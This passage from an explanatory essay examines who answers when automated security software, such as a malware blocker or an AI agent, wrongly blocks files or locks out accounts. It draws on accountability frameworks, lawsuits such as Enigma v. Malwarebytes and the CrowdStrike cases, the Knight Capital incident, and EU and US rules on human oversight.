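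When a vendor upholds a challenge, it has to narrow the rule and send the change to every customer. It must also get quarantined files restored, preferably without leaving the repair to users as McAfee did in 2010. The vendor can search its records for the file's hash to find the machines that blocked it, then confirm that each has the file back. It should also check what else the rule blocked, because other developers may have the same problem without knowing it.

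The developer should then get a reply stating the outcome, the cause, the version of the update that corrects it and any way to prevent a repeat. Prevention is difficult because the next release will have a different hash. Microsoft does not accept advance requests to add programs to a list of known harmless files. It says that signing files consistently helps its researchers recognise a developer's work and sometimes leads them to add a program to the list.

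A vendor may block a file again after clearing it, even if the file hasn't changed. On the Microsoft Tech Community forum page *false detection*, a developer complains that Defender began blocking a program again a few months after Microsoft accepted that the detection was wrong. This is only one anecdote, but any new rule or model could bring back an old mistake. A vendor can guard against this by keeping every wrongly blocked program, with the developer's permission, and testing each update on the collection before releasing it. Developers should also keep their own copy of the determination, because Microsoft states on its form that it retains submission details for up to 30 days.

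### Measuring whether challenges work

Suppose a faulty rule blocks the label program in all 2,000 shops at 9:00 on Monday. One shop complains at 9:30, and its IT contractor restores the program at 10:00. The developer submits the file that afternoon, the vendor corrects the rule at 17:00 on Tuesday, and the last shop gets its program back at 9:00 on Wednesday.

The contractor could report a response time of 30 minutes, but the shop went without its program for an hour, and the last shop went without its program for two days. As with a wrongly isolated server, the vendor should measure the time from block to restoration for everyone affected. It should report the slowest cases as well as the median, and it has to include unresolved cases. If eight people get their files back within an hour and two are still waiting after a week, an average of only the closed cases would be under an hour.

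The vendor should publish separate figures for how long it takes to correct a rule for all customers and how long it takes to reply to developers. It could also usefully report the share of corrected mistakes that recur within, say, six months.

The share of challenges that reviewers uphold is harder to interpret. If a deployer receives 40 challenges in a week and upholds 10, the software may have been right about the other 30, or the reviewers may have deferred to it. To check, a second analyst can re-examine some of the rejected challenges without knowing the first decision. Upholding nearly every challenge would not be a good sign either, because people who write malware can also dispute a detection, so the deployer should count how many released files later turned out to be harmful.

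It should also compare the number of upheld challenges with the number of mistakes. In the running example, the software wrongly blocks files about 700 times a week, so 10 upheld challenges would cover only 1.4 per cent of the mistakes. Some of the other blocks may have stopped files that nobody needed. But some people probably never saw a notice, and others probably gave up and switched to another program, so the developer lost customers without finding out why.

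## Who answers for a wrong decision

The payroll clerk has her program back, but she can still ask who was responsible for the two hours she lost. No person decided to block the program. The vendor trained the model, the head of security chose the threshold, and nobody recorded in the antivirus software that the IT department had approved the update. If the company pays an outside firm (a managed-service provider) to watch its alerts, that firm may have left this one unread. The analyst took until 11:00 to restore the file. Each of them controlled part of the process, and each can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented the mistake.

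### The gap and the person who fills it

People usually hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person had some control over it and could have known it might happen. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control, so neither meets these conditions. He called this problem the responsibility gap.

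The responsibility gap is narrower in malware blocking, because the head of security knew roughly how many harmless files her threshold would block. She is responsible for that policy in the ordinary sense. That is little comfort to the clerk, who was harmed by an individual mistake that no person made.

An organisation may also hold the wrong person responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Suppose the company's inquiry finds that the alert appeared at 9:00 and the analyst opened it at 10:50, and blames the delay on slow work. The analyst may have been slow, but did not choose the threshold, did not know about the approval and may have had hundreds of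 other alerts to read. Reprimanding the analyst would also not stop the software from blocking next month's update.

### Writing down who has to do what

Ghanem distinguishes the operator, the supervisor and the accountable owner as three separate human roles. In the clerk's company, the operator could be the analyst who handles alerts, the supervisor could be a shift leader who can halt the software, and the owner would be the head of security. The analyst would answer for how quickly and carefully they handled the alert, and the head of security for whether the threshold was sensible. Ghanem assigns accountability only to people, arguing that no one may delegate it under current governance instruments.

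Naming an owner lets the clerk know whom to ask, but it does not guarantee that the owner has much control. If the vendor replaces its model overnight and the company is tied to a three-year contract, the head of security has accepted a risk that the vendor can change. She too could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent.

Kang and colleagues spread accountability duties across organisations. Their framework, SecODD, records each party's role, authority, duty and evidence.

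| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, including the supervisor of its security operations centre | Make a person take over, halt the agent or suspend its authority | Write the limits, approve high-impact actions, rehearse overrides and rollbacks | Versions of the limits, records of approvals, drills and halts |
| Vendor | Issue urgent updates, warn of changes in the model's behaviour, withdraw scripted responses | Test the tool within its limits, disclose known weaknesses, deliver updates on time | Model versions, update records, test results |
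| Managed-service provider | Hold back actions that await approval, trigger a report to a registry | Monitor as agreed, preserve data, cooperate with investigators | Log of escalations, record of whether it met agreed service levels |

After an incident, investigators check each row to find which control failed and who could have prevented or detected the failure. More than one party can be at fault. In the scenario where an agent mistakes an approved migration for ransomware, Kang and colleagues fault the deployer for not passing on the planned change, the supplier for the agent's sensitivity to changing data, and the infrastructure provider for its delivery of logs. In the payroll case, the deployer would be mainly at fault, because only the deployer could have connected its own approvals to the antivirus software.

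The first row of the table combines the deploying organisation and the supervisor, even though Kang and colleagues say that authority is split between them. A company could use that row to blame its own failures on the supervisor, who may have a duty to rehearse overrides but no budget for it. The analyst does not appear at all. A deployer that adopts the table should give the organisation, the supervisor and the analyst separate rows, and check that nobody has a duty without the authority to carry it out.

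Kang and colleagues also list seven conditions that a deployer should meet before it can claim to have taken due care:

1. The deployer has declared the agent's operating domain and a list of forbidden actions, and keeps every version.
2. People authorise high-impact actions beforehand and review them within a set time.
3. Independent testers have attacked the agent and run it in shadow mode, where it makes decisions but cannot carry them out.
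4. A tamper-evident log records inputs, versions, scores, commands and overrides.
5. The deployer installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. People can override the agent through more than one channel, and they rehearse overrides and rollbacks on a published schedule.
7. The deployer reports incidents to a registry in stages, after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

They call this set of conditions a safe harbour, but do not propose that it should give legal immunity. It organises the evidence a deployer could show to a court, an insurer or a customer.

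The fifth condition could work against careful deployers. If McAfee had labelled its faulty 2010 update safety-critical, a company that installed it everywhere at once would have met the condition, while one that tested it on a few machines first might have missed the deadline. Vendors' deadlines need to leave time for a staged release.

### Scoring a mass lockout

Kang and colleagues combine these ideas in a formula for how much a deployer has to answer for after an incident:

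L = a × (1 if the action was outside the authorised domain, otherwise 0)
 + b × (1 − probability of a timely override)
 + c × (1 if a due-care condition failed, otherwise 0)

The weights a, b and c are policy choices. L does not set damages or divide responsibility between the deployer and anyone else.

They apply it to their second scenario, the lockout in which an agent mistakes login failures caused by drifting clocks for an attack. Besides the missing cap on revocations, investigators find that the agent had no notice that maintenance was under way, that nobody had tested it with drifting clocks, and that the matter reached a person only after the agent had acted.

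Suppose all three weights are 1 and the chance of a timely override was 10 per cent. Kang and colleagues count the first two terms, because the agent acted outside its domain and nobody could stop it in time. That gives 1 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.9.

It is hard to see why the third term is zero, because the second due-care condition requires people to authorise high-impact actions beforehand, and in this scenario they got involved afterwards. If investigators treat that as a failed condition, the score rises to 2.9 and the missing override counts twice. It could count a third time, because in the sample domain Kang and colleagues provide, actions on production accounts need two people's approval, so an agent that acts without approval is also outside its domain.

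Counting it twice is defensible if the two terms measure different things. The second term can measure whether anyone could have intervened that night, and the third whether the deployer had prepared properly. A company that held every drill might still fail to intervene because its on-call analyst had no phone signal, while a company that never rehearsed might have an analyst who happened to be watching. The two terms stay separate only if investigators look for evidence about preparation and do not infer poor preparation from the lack of intervention.

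The formula has a more serious problem, which appears when the same weights are applied to other cases.

| Case | Outside domain | No timely override | Due-care failure | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout, as Kang and colleagues score it | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Lockout, with the missing override also a due-care failure | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Same lockout, but the deployer had authorised it during maintenance | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
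| One harmless file blocked, within the limits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the deployer has halved its score by giving the agent more authority. The requirement for independent testing would discourage this only if the testers tried everything the wider domain allowed. The fourth row scores higher than the third because nobody can override a file block in time. L does not include the size of the harm, so it does not reflect that a lockout of the whole company does far more harm than a file block.

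The separate terms are still useful as questions for an investigation, which is the purpose Kang and colleagues give them. The total is much less useful. Kang and colleagues have tested the framework only on two scenarios they constructed, so the passes and failures follow from their own assumptions rather than from measurements at a working security operations centre. They say the weights need calibrating with real data. It is also unknown whether two teams of investigators would give the same incident the same score.

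### Answering without being at fault

Sometimes a deployer meets every condition and the software stays within its limits, yet somebody still loses a program on payday. Baum and colleagues argue that a person has to answer for the decision even then.

Baum and colleagues base accountability on the duties that come with a role. A driver has a duty to guard against collisions, and a surgeon against injuring the patient. On their account, someone who deploys an AI agent likewise has a duty to guard against the harms it may do, and she carries out that duty by setting the agent's limits, inspecting what it does and revising those limits. They then apply a principle from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, that what people must answer for depends on what they had a duty to guard against. After a mistake, the person who set the limits therefore has to show that they were adequate for her role, whether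 or not she foresaw that particular mistake.

Someone who must answer for a decision does not necessarily deserve blame for it. The head of security might justify the block by arguing that a threshold of 90 was right even though it causes occasional mistakes. Or she might excuse it by admitting that the limits had a gap and explaining why she could not reasonably have known about it. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify the block nor excuse it.

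The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for conduct they had an opportunity to reconsider, and that they had no such opportunity if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that a person who had no chance to notice the problem at the time may still have had an earlier chance to take precautions against problems of that type. The head of security could not have stopped the block at 9:00, but she had months to arrange for approvals to reach the antivirus software. Because this duty to answer does not depend on fault, Baum and colleagues call it strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict liability in law.

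The people whose interests the limits should protect, including the clerk, are owed an answer. She keeps that right even if nobody can reconstruct why the model gave the program 93 per cent, so a company cannot refuse to answer on the grounds that its own software is obscure.

Kiener's reply works well if the type of harm is fairly specific. A head of security can take precautions against the software blocking a program that the IT department has approved. If the type were "something going wrong with the software", she would have to answer for everything, and her answers would soon become a formality. Baum and colleagues rely on a person's role to determine how broad the type is, but a title like "head of security" leaves that fairly open.

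More than one party can be fully answerable for the same harm. If the vendor's software fails to follow reasonable limits, the vendor has to answer for that, and so does the person who set the limits. The fact that someone else could have prevented the harm is therefore not necessarily a defence. But Baum and colleagues develop their account for one person supervising an agent. They leave out supervision shared by several people or carried out by an institution, and most companies with a security operations centre have one or both. They also leave open who should pay compensation.

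One objection concerns moral luck, the effect of chance on how people judge one another. Suppose two heads of security set identical limits with equal care. One's software blocks a payroll program on payday, and the other's blocks a game that nobody wanted. Baum and colleagues accept that any role involves some luck, but reply that both people are equally answerable and that luck affects only whether their answers turn out to be justifications, excuses or neither. In practice, though, only the first is likely to face questions, because nobody complains about the game. Random audits would reduce this unfairness, because both could then be questioned.

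Another objection is that written limits and inspection records can give an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues concede that people can follow their procedure just for show, and claim only that their requirements make this easier to recognise. For example, an auditor might notice that an owner had renewed the limits eight times without changing a word, although reviewers had reported mistakes every month.

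### Blocking a competitor

Courts ask narrower questions, such as whether a law protects the vendor from being sued. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives immunity to providers of software that helps users block violent, sexual or "otherwise objectionable" material. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gave this immunity to an antivirus vendor. One of the judges, Raymond Fisher, worried that the immunity might extend too far and suggested a limit. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Restricts Immunity for Filtering Objectionable Content*, no court held in the next ten years that a maker of such software could be liable under that limit.

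In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit limited the immunity that section 230 gives to makers of filtering software. The two companies sold competing security products. Malwarebytes classified Enigma's programs as "potentially unwanted" and quarantined them, and Enigma alleged that it did so to take Enigma's customers. A district court dismissed the case under section 230. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the statute's phrase "otherwise objectionable" does not cover software that a vendor objects to for anticompetitive reasons. *Ninth Circuit Reaffirms Limit on Section 230 Immunity for Filtering Objectionable Content* explains that the court rejected Malwarebytes's claim to "unfettered discretion" over what to block.

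In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, Tushnet (2020) notes that one judge dissented, arguing that the statute's wording contains no such limit. She also notes that in December 2019 the majority removed from its first opinion a passage saying that vendors could not block content because of who provided it. That change matters to antivirus vendors because a developer's reputation is useful evidence about whether a file is malware.

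Goldman, in *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous*, predicted that the decision would paralyse security vendors and leave users less safe. He was right that it makes lawsuits easier to bring, since any competitor can allege a bad motive, and even a vendor that wins has to pay its lawyers. *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma's Lawsuit Without Section 230's Help* (Goldman, 2021) reports that the parties litigated for two more years before the district court dismissed the case again, this time on its merits. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived part of the case.

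The responsibility gap did not block Enigma's claim, because the claim concerned how people at Malwarebytes had configured the software and why. But a test based on motive does little to help victims of an honest mistake. The small company with the label-printing program does not compete with any antivirus vendor. If a model blocks its program for being rare and unsigned, the vendor would probably keep its immunity in courts that follow this ruling, and the company would have to rely on the vendor's own appeal process.

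### Suing over a faulty update

In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update made Windows computers crash. Delta Air Lines says the update forced it to cancel more than 7,000 flights and cost it about $500 million, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia that October. In May 2025, Judge Ellerbe dismissed some of Delta's claims but let others proceed, including gross negligence, computer trespass and a narrowed fraud claim.

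In its negligence claim, Delta alleges that trying the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, according to the judge's summary quoted in The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* adds that the judge was applying the "indulgent standards" of this early stage. She decided only whether the allegations would be enough if they were true, not whether CrowdStrike was negligent.

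News reports disagreed about who had won. Reuters wrote that Delta could pursue most of its case, while Transportation Today's headline was *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. They differed partly because a claim can survive without being worth much. The companies' contract caps CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses, and Georgia's economic loss rule generally stops a company from getting around such terms by suing for negligence. CrowdStrike's lawyer said that if Delta won anything, it would be in the "single-digit millions of dollars", less than 2 per cent of the loss Delta claims. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reports CrowdStrike's view that the negligence claim survived only because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship", which courts rarely recognise between businesses.

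The case is unresolved. In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, was still going on.

Other claimants have done worse. In June 2025, a federal judge dismissed a negligence and public nuisance suit by airline passengers, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that one passenger has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that lower courts disagree about the scope of the Airline Deregulation Act. Shareholders accused CrowdStrike of hiding inadequate testing. Reuters reports that a judge dismissed their suit in January 2026 because they had not plausibly shown an intent to defraud, though he found two statements questionable. He allowed them to file an amended complaint.

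The software's failure harmed the passengers, who, like the payroll clerk, had no contract with its vendor. Baum and colleagues argue that such people can be entitled to an answer whether or not anyone was at fault. Discovery is perhaps the nearest legal equivalent, because it can force a company to disclose what it did, even before anyone has proved fault. But Delta reached that stage only by alleging serious fault, and the passengers' case ended before any court decided whether CrowdStrike had been negligent. CrowdStrike did publish an account of the technical causes, but a company can choose what to include in a voluntary explanation.

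The consequences are also spread widely. CrowdStrike says it has offered settlements to some customers and that its insurance will cover the full total, which it describes as immaterial. It has agreed to indemnify its directors and certain executives, so an individual named as responsible may not have to pay. Its share price fell 32 per cent in the 11 days after the outage, a much larger penalty than any court has imposed, but shareholders who had nothing to do with testing the update bore most of that loss.

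SecODD would make the vendor responsible for an unsafe update. Delta's contract shows why a deployer should compare any such table of responsibilities with the contract it has signed. A vendor's duty to test its updates is worth much less if the contract caps damages far below the likely loss.

Neither case settles who should pay when a model mistakes a harmless file for malware. Enigma complained about a classification it said was deliberate, and CrowdStrike's update crashed computers without classifying anything as a threat.

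### The charge that oversight is a shield

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, argues that companies use human reviewers to shield themselves from liability. In its example, a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift takes on legal liability without really reviewing them. When people clearly cannot keep up, companies buy automated oversight tools, which are often built on the same models as the systems they monitor and so miss the same errors. Everyone then has a record of approval, but nobody has checked whether the approved claims are true. The post calls this "liability laundering" and compares it with credit ratings before 2008, when the companies being rated paid for their ratings.

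The post overstates its case when it concludes that no human review can catch errors such as invented citations. Its main evidence is a single case in which a prestigious law firm filed citations invented by an AI system. In Yan's experiment, the people who approved actions one by one stopped more than half of those that went too far. The argument about signatures is much stronger at high volume, where a reviewer may have only seconds for each decision.

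Ghanem agrees that systems built from the same materials tend to fail together, but does not think this makes automated checks worthless. A different model, a mathematical proof, or a conventional program that applies fixed rules can provide an independent check for the kinds of error it covers. Baum and colleagues reply that complete paperwork does not release anyone from accountability. The duty to answer for a decision falls on the person who could set the precautions, whether or not a subordinate signed the approval.

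These replies show who should be held responsible, but a company that investigates itself can still blame someone else. A deployer could make that harder by requiring every inquiry to record what each person could have done differently, and when. In the payroll case, the analyst could have restored the program sooner and saved the clerk up to two hours. The head of security could have connected the approvals to the antivirus software at any time in the preceding months, and the software would then have let the update run.

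## What regulators require when no one can approve each decision

A company that investigates itself can decide how thoroughly to do it, but a regulator can require the company to prepare and penalise it if it doesn't. Financial regulators have done this for years because trading programs send orders too quickly for a person to approve each one. Some of their documents are binding rules, while others are guidance on how to follow a rule or proposals that nobody has adopted yet.

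### Limits on trading programs

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) binds EU investment firms that trade by algorithm. Before a firm uses a trading algorithm, it must limit the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades and markets it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it can build up. These limits amount to an action envelope, though the regulation doesn't use that term. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the deployment, and the firm must record who made each material change to the software, who approved it and when.

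Software then checks each order before it reaches the market and blocks any that are unusually large or priced outside a set range. It also limits how many messages the firm can send. A throttle counts how often a strategy has run and switches the system off at a preset number, so no one has to react quickly enough to stop it. The system stays off until a designated member of staff decides to switch it on again.

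The trader in charge and a risk team that does not report to that trader must both monitor the algorithm while it trades. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, but the people monitoring only have to act "as soon as possible". The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from. Otherwise, stopping one faulty algorithm would mean cancelling everybody's orders.

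The firm assesses its systems and controls once a year. Its risk team writes a report, its internal auditors (if it has any) check it, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the busiest level of the previous six months. A security operations centre could benefit from copying this test, because alert consoles and override channels are most likely to fail on the days when people need them.

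The regulation does not mention AI. The EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, gives guidance on applying the trading rules in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). According to *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, ESMA expects firms to consider in their annual self-assessments how AI affects their algorithms. The briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises clients to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

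The main US rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, is shorter (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). A broker with direct access to a market must have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The rule sets no deadline for alerts and does not mention a kill function.

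The controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes limited exceptions. A broker can let another broker that knows the customer better run certain regulatory checks, but the first broker remains responsible for the whole system.

In June 2026 the SEC proposed changes to this rule. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) describes them as conforming amendments, which follow from a plan to repeal other trading rules. They do not seem aimed at the limits on orders.

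### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The US rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

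In July 2012 Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. It reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had formerly switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

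The program turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

At 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system began sending emails to a group of Knight's staff. It sent 97 in total, naming the order program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The emails arrived in real time, so a rule requiring alerts within five seconds would not have made any difference, and Knight instead needed somebody whose job was to read them.

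After the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight's main monitoring screen did not raise an alarm or display the limit, so anyone watching had to remember it and compare it with a position figure that lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and its technicians looked for the fault while the program went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began running Power Peg too. Restoring the previous version is the standard response to a faulty update, but in this case the fault was in the older code. A security team that withdraws a suspicious detection rule can make the same mistake if it does not know which version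 caused the trouble.

Releasing the update in stages had not helped either. Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the stock exchange programme it was written for did not start until 1 August, so the early servers had no real orders of that kind to process.

Knight had carried out the reviews the rule required, though not well. Staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem but did not look for broader ways to stop erroneous orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he was supposed to certify that its controls did comply. The SEC found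 that the wording was an unintentional drafting error. The executive believed he was certifying the right thing, so a correctly worded certificate would probably have been no more informative.

SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had lost that much about every 70 seconds, on average. Fear of such trading losses gives brokers a much stronger reason to be careful than the penalty does. Security vendors and deployers have less of this incentive, because much of the harm from a wrongly blocked file falls on others, such as the payroll clerk or the company that wrote the program. A regulator's penalty would therefore matter more in malware blocking than in trading.

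### Which trading duties suit a malware blocker

| Trading duty | Nearest equivalent for malware blocking | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits before deployment | Cap the number of machines or files that one rule can affect | Yes |
| Record who changed and approved the software | Keep the same record for rules, thresholds and exclusions | Yes, though the vendor holds part of it |
| Raise an alert within five seconds | Raise an alert when a rule's block rate jumps | Yes, if somebody has to respond |
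| Compare the firm's logs with the exchange's | Compare an agent's log with the network equipment's | Yes for isolating machines, less easily for blocking files |
| Keep direct and exclusive control of the limits | Let only the deployer change its thresholds, exclusions and pauses | Partly, because the vendor controls the model |
| Cancel all outstanding orders | Switch off all blocking | No |

A broker that stops trading loses business and may be stuck with positions it can't sell, but a company that switches off its malware protection exposes every computer it has, which is what an attacker would want. For security tools, a better model than the EU regulation's kill function is its requirement that firms be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and test their arrangements every year. The equivalent for malware blocking would be a duty to have a tested way of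 suspending one detection rule while the others keep running.

An AI agent that isolates servers is easier to halt. The antivirus software keeps running and analysts can still isolate servers themselves, so the company's only loss is a slower response.

Mistakes in malware blocking are also harder to recognise. Knight's program should never have traded more shares than its customers ordered, and the SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it. That comparison needs no judgement about the market, but malware blocking has no correct number of blocks to check against. An automatic shutdown after a fixed number of repetitions is therefore riskier for a malware blocker than for a trading program.

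The EU holds investment firms fully responsible for trading software they buy, and requires them to have enough knowledge and documentation to meet their obligations. A similar duty would give organizations that deploy antivirus software a reason to demand version identifiers and notice of major changes from their vendors. A large bank could probably get these, but a shop with five computers could not, and would be responsible for a model it had no way to examine. In that case, placing more of the duty on the vendor would be fairer.

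### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains several duties that would help the payroll clerk, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems.

- **Logging (Article 12).** The system must be able to record events automatically.
- **Oversight (Article 14).** The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely.
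- **Use (Article 26).** The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Explanation (Article 86).** A person whom certain decisions significantly affect can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products or because its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The Annex III entry closest to a malware blocker covers safety components used in running critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity and critical digital infrastructure. But under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals are not binding on their own, though courts use them to interpret the articles. The antivirus program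 on the clerk's computer is therefore almost certainly not high-risk, and a similar program protecting a power station's network probably isn't either.

The word "solely" leaves some room for doubt. Suppose a water company uses one AI agent to watch for both intruders and dangerous pressure changes, and lets it close valves. The company could not easily claim that the agent is solely for cybersecurity, and the recital gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component.

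A security product can also be high-risk under Annex III if it is intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A tool that scores employees on how likely they are to steal data, and sends the scores to their managers, could qualify even if its vendor calls it a security product.

Article 86 excludes the critical-infrastructure category. If the water company's agent were high-risk only because it fell into that category, a person it harmed would have no right to an explanation under the article, though the company would still have to keep logs and provide oversight. An employee whose manager used the risk score against them might have that right.

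The duties in Articles 12, 14 and 26 do not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter but also depends on the high-risk classification.

When the duties do apply, deployers of very fast systems will need to know whether Article 14 requires someone to be able to stop each action. Baum and Laux think it requires a person who can correct the system, not one who approves every decision. Baum and colleagues go further and suggest that their cycle of setting and revising limits arguably counts as oversight under the Act. The Act partly supports them, because it allows oversight measures to vary with the system's risk, autonomy and context. But it also refers to oversight while the system is in use, and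 to a stop button or something similar. A deployer that sets careful limits but can't halt its system would be taking a considerable legal risk.

### Blocking a file and suspending a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

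Quarantining a file will rarely meet that test. The software makes a decision about a program, and losing the program for two hours inconveniences the clerk but probably doesn't affect them significantly in the law's sense. The small company that sells the label-printing program might lose half its customers, but Article 22 protects only individuals.

Suspending an account is different. Suppose a courier gets all his work through an app. On Friday evening, security software flags his password as stolen and suspends his account, and nobody looks at the case until Monday. Article 22 probably applies, because the decision is about him and costs him a weekend's pay. It probably would not apply if he could unlock the account in two minutes by entering a code from his phone.

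Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. This can happen after the decision, so the company can suspend the account without waiting for approval. The app's operator has a good argument that it needed to suspend the courier's account immediately to protect it, but a much weaker one that it needed to leave him locked out all weekend. The safest arrangement is a short automatic suspension, a quick way for the courier to prove who he is, and a person on duty who can restore the account.

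A company might instead try to avoid Article 22 by having an analyst approve each suspension. Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read the article as demanding a human in the loop. But European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the person's involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An analyst who approves every suspension within two seconds is unlikely to meet this standard. A supervisor who can override suspensions may satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act while leaving them subject to Article 22 of the GDPR, because the software still makes each decision the supervisor doesn't override.

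Vendors may have duties too. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score. A security vendor is in a somewhat similar position if it scores the likelihood that an account has been stolen and its customers nearly always suspend accounts with high scores. A court might still distinguish the two, because a credit score is a prediction about a person, while the security score is mainly about whether somebody else is using the account.

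### US agencies and the armed forces

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which binds US federal agencies but not private companies. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, roughly AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to important services. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists seven practices, including testing and an impact assessment before deployment, continuing monitoring with periodic human review, and human oversight, intervention and accountability in proportion to the risk. The National Law Review reports that agencies must also offer remedies or appeals to the people affected.

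If immediate human intervention was not practicable, the 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced required the agency to provide a fail-safe that minimised the risk of significant harm. M-25-21 also requires a suitable fail-safe, where one is practicable.

Microsoft Defender by default lets a file run if it can't reach a verdict before the holding time ends. This may be sensible on an office computer but dangerous on one that controls a dam, so an agency needs to choose the fail-safe separately for each type of machine and record why.

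Ordinary antivirus software is probably not high-impact under the memorandum, but an agent with authority to disconnect the servers that pay out benefits could be. According to the National Law Review, agencies must stop or pause high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum requirements. For a security agent, this duty has the same drawback as a trading firm's kill function, unless the agency has people or simpler tools ready to take over. An agency can also waive a minimum practice if it reports the waiver publicly and justifies it. That is a reasonable compromise for a security tool, since outsiders can at least see that the agency is running it without the usual safeguard.

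The memorandum does not cover national security systems. For weapons, the Department of Defense has Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that binds its staff. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it covers neither a military malware blocker nor software that attacks another country's networks by itself. Other law still applies to both, including US statutes that require the military to report some operations to Congress.

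### Telling legislatures about autonomous cyber operations

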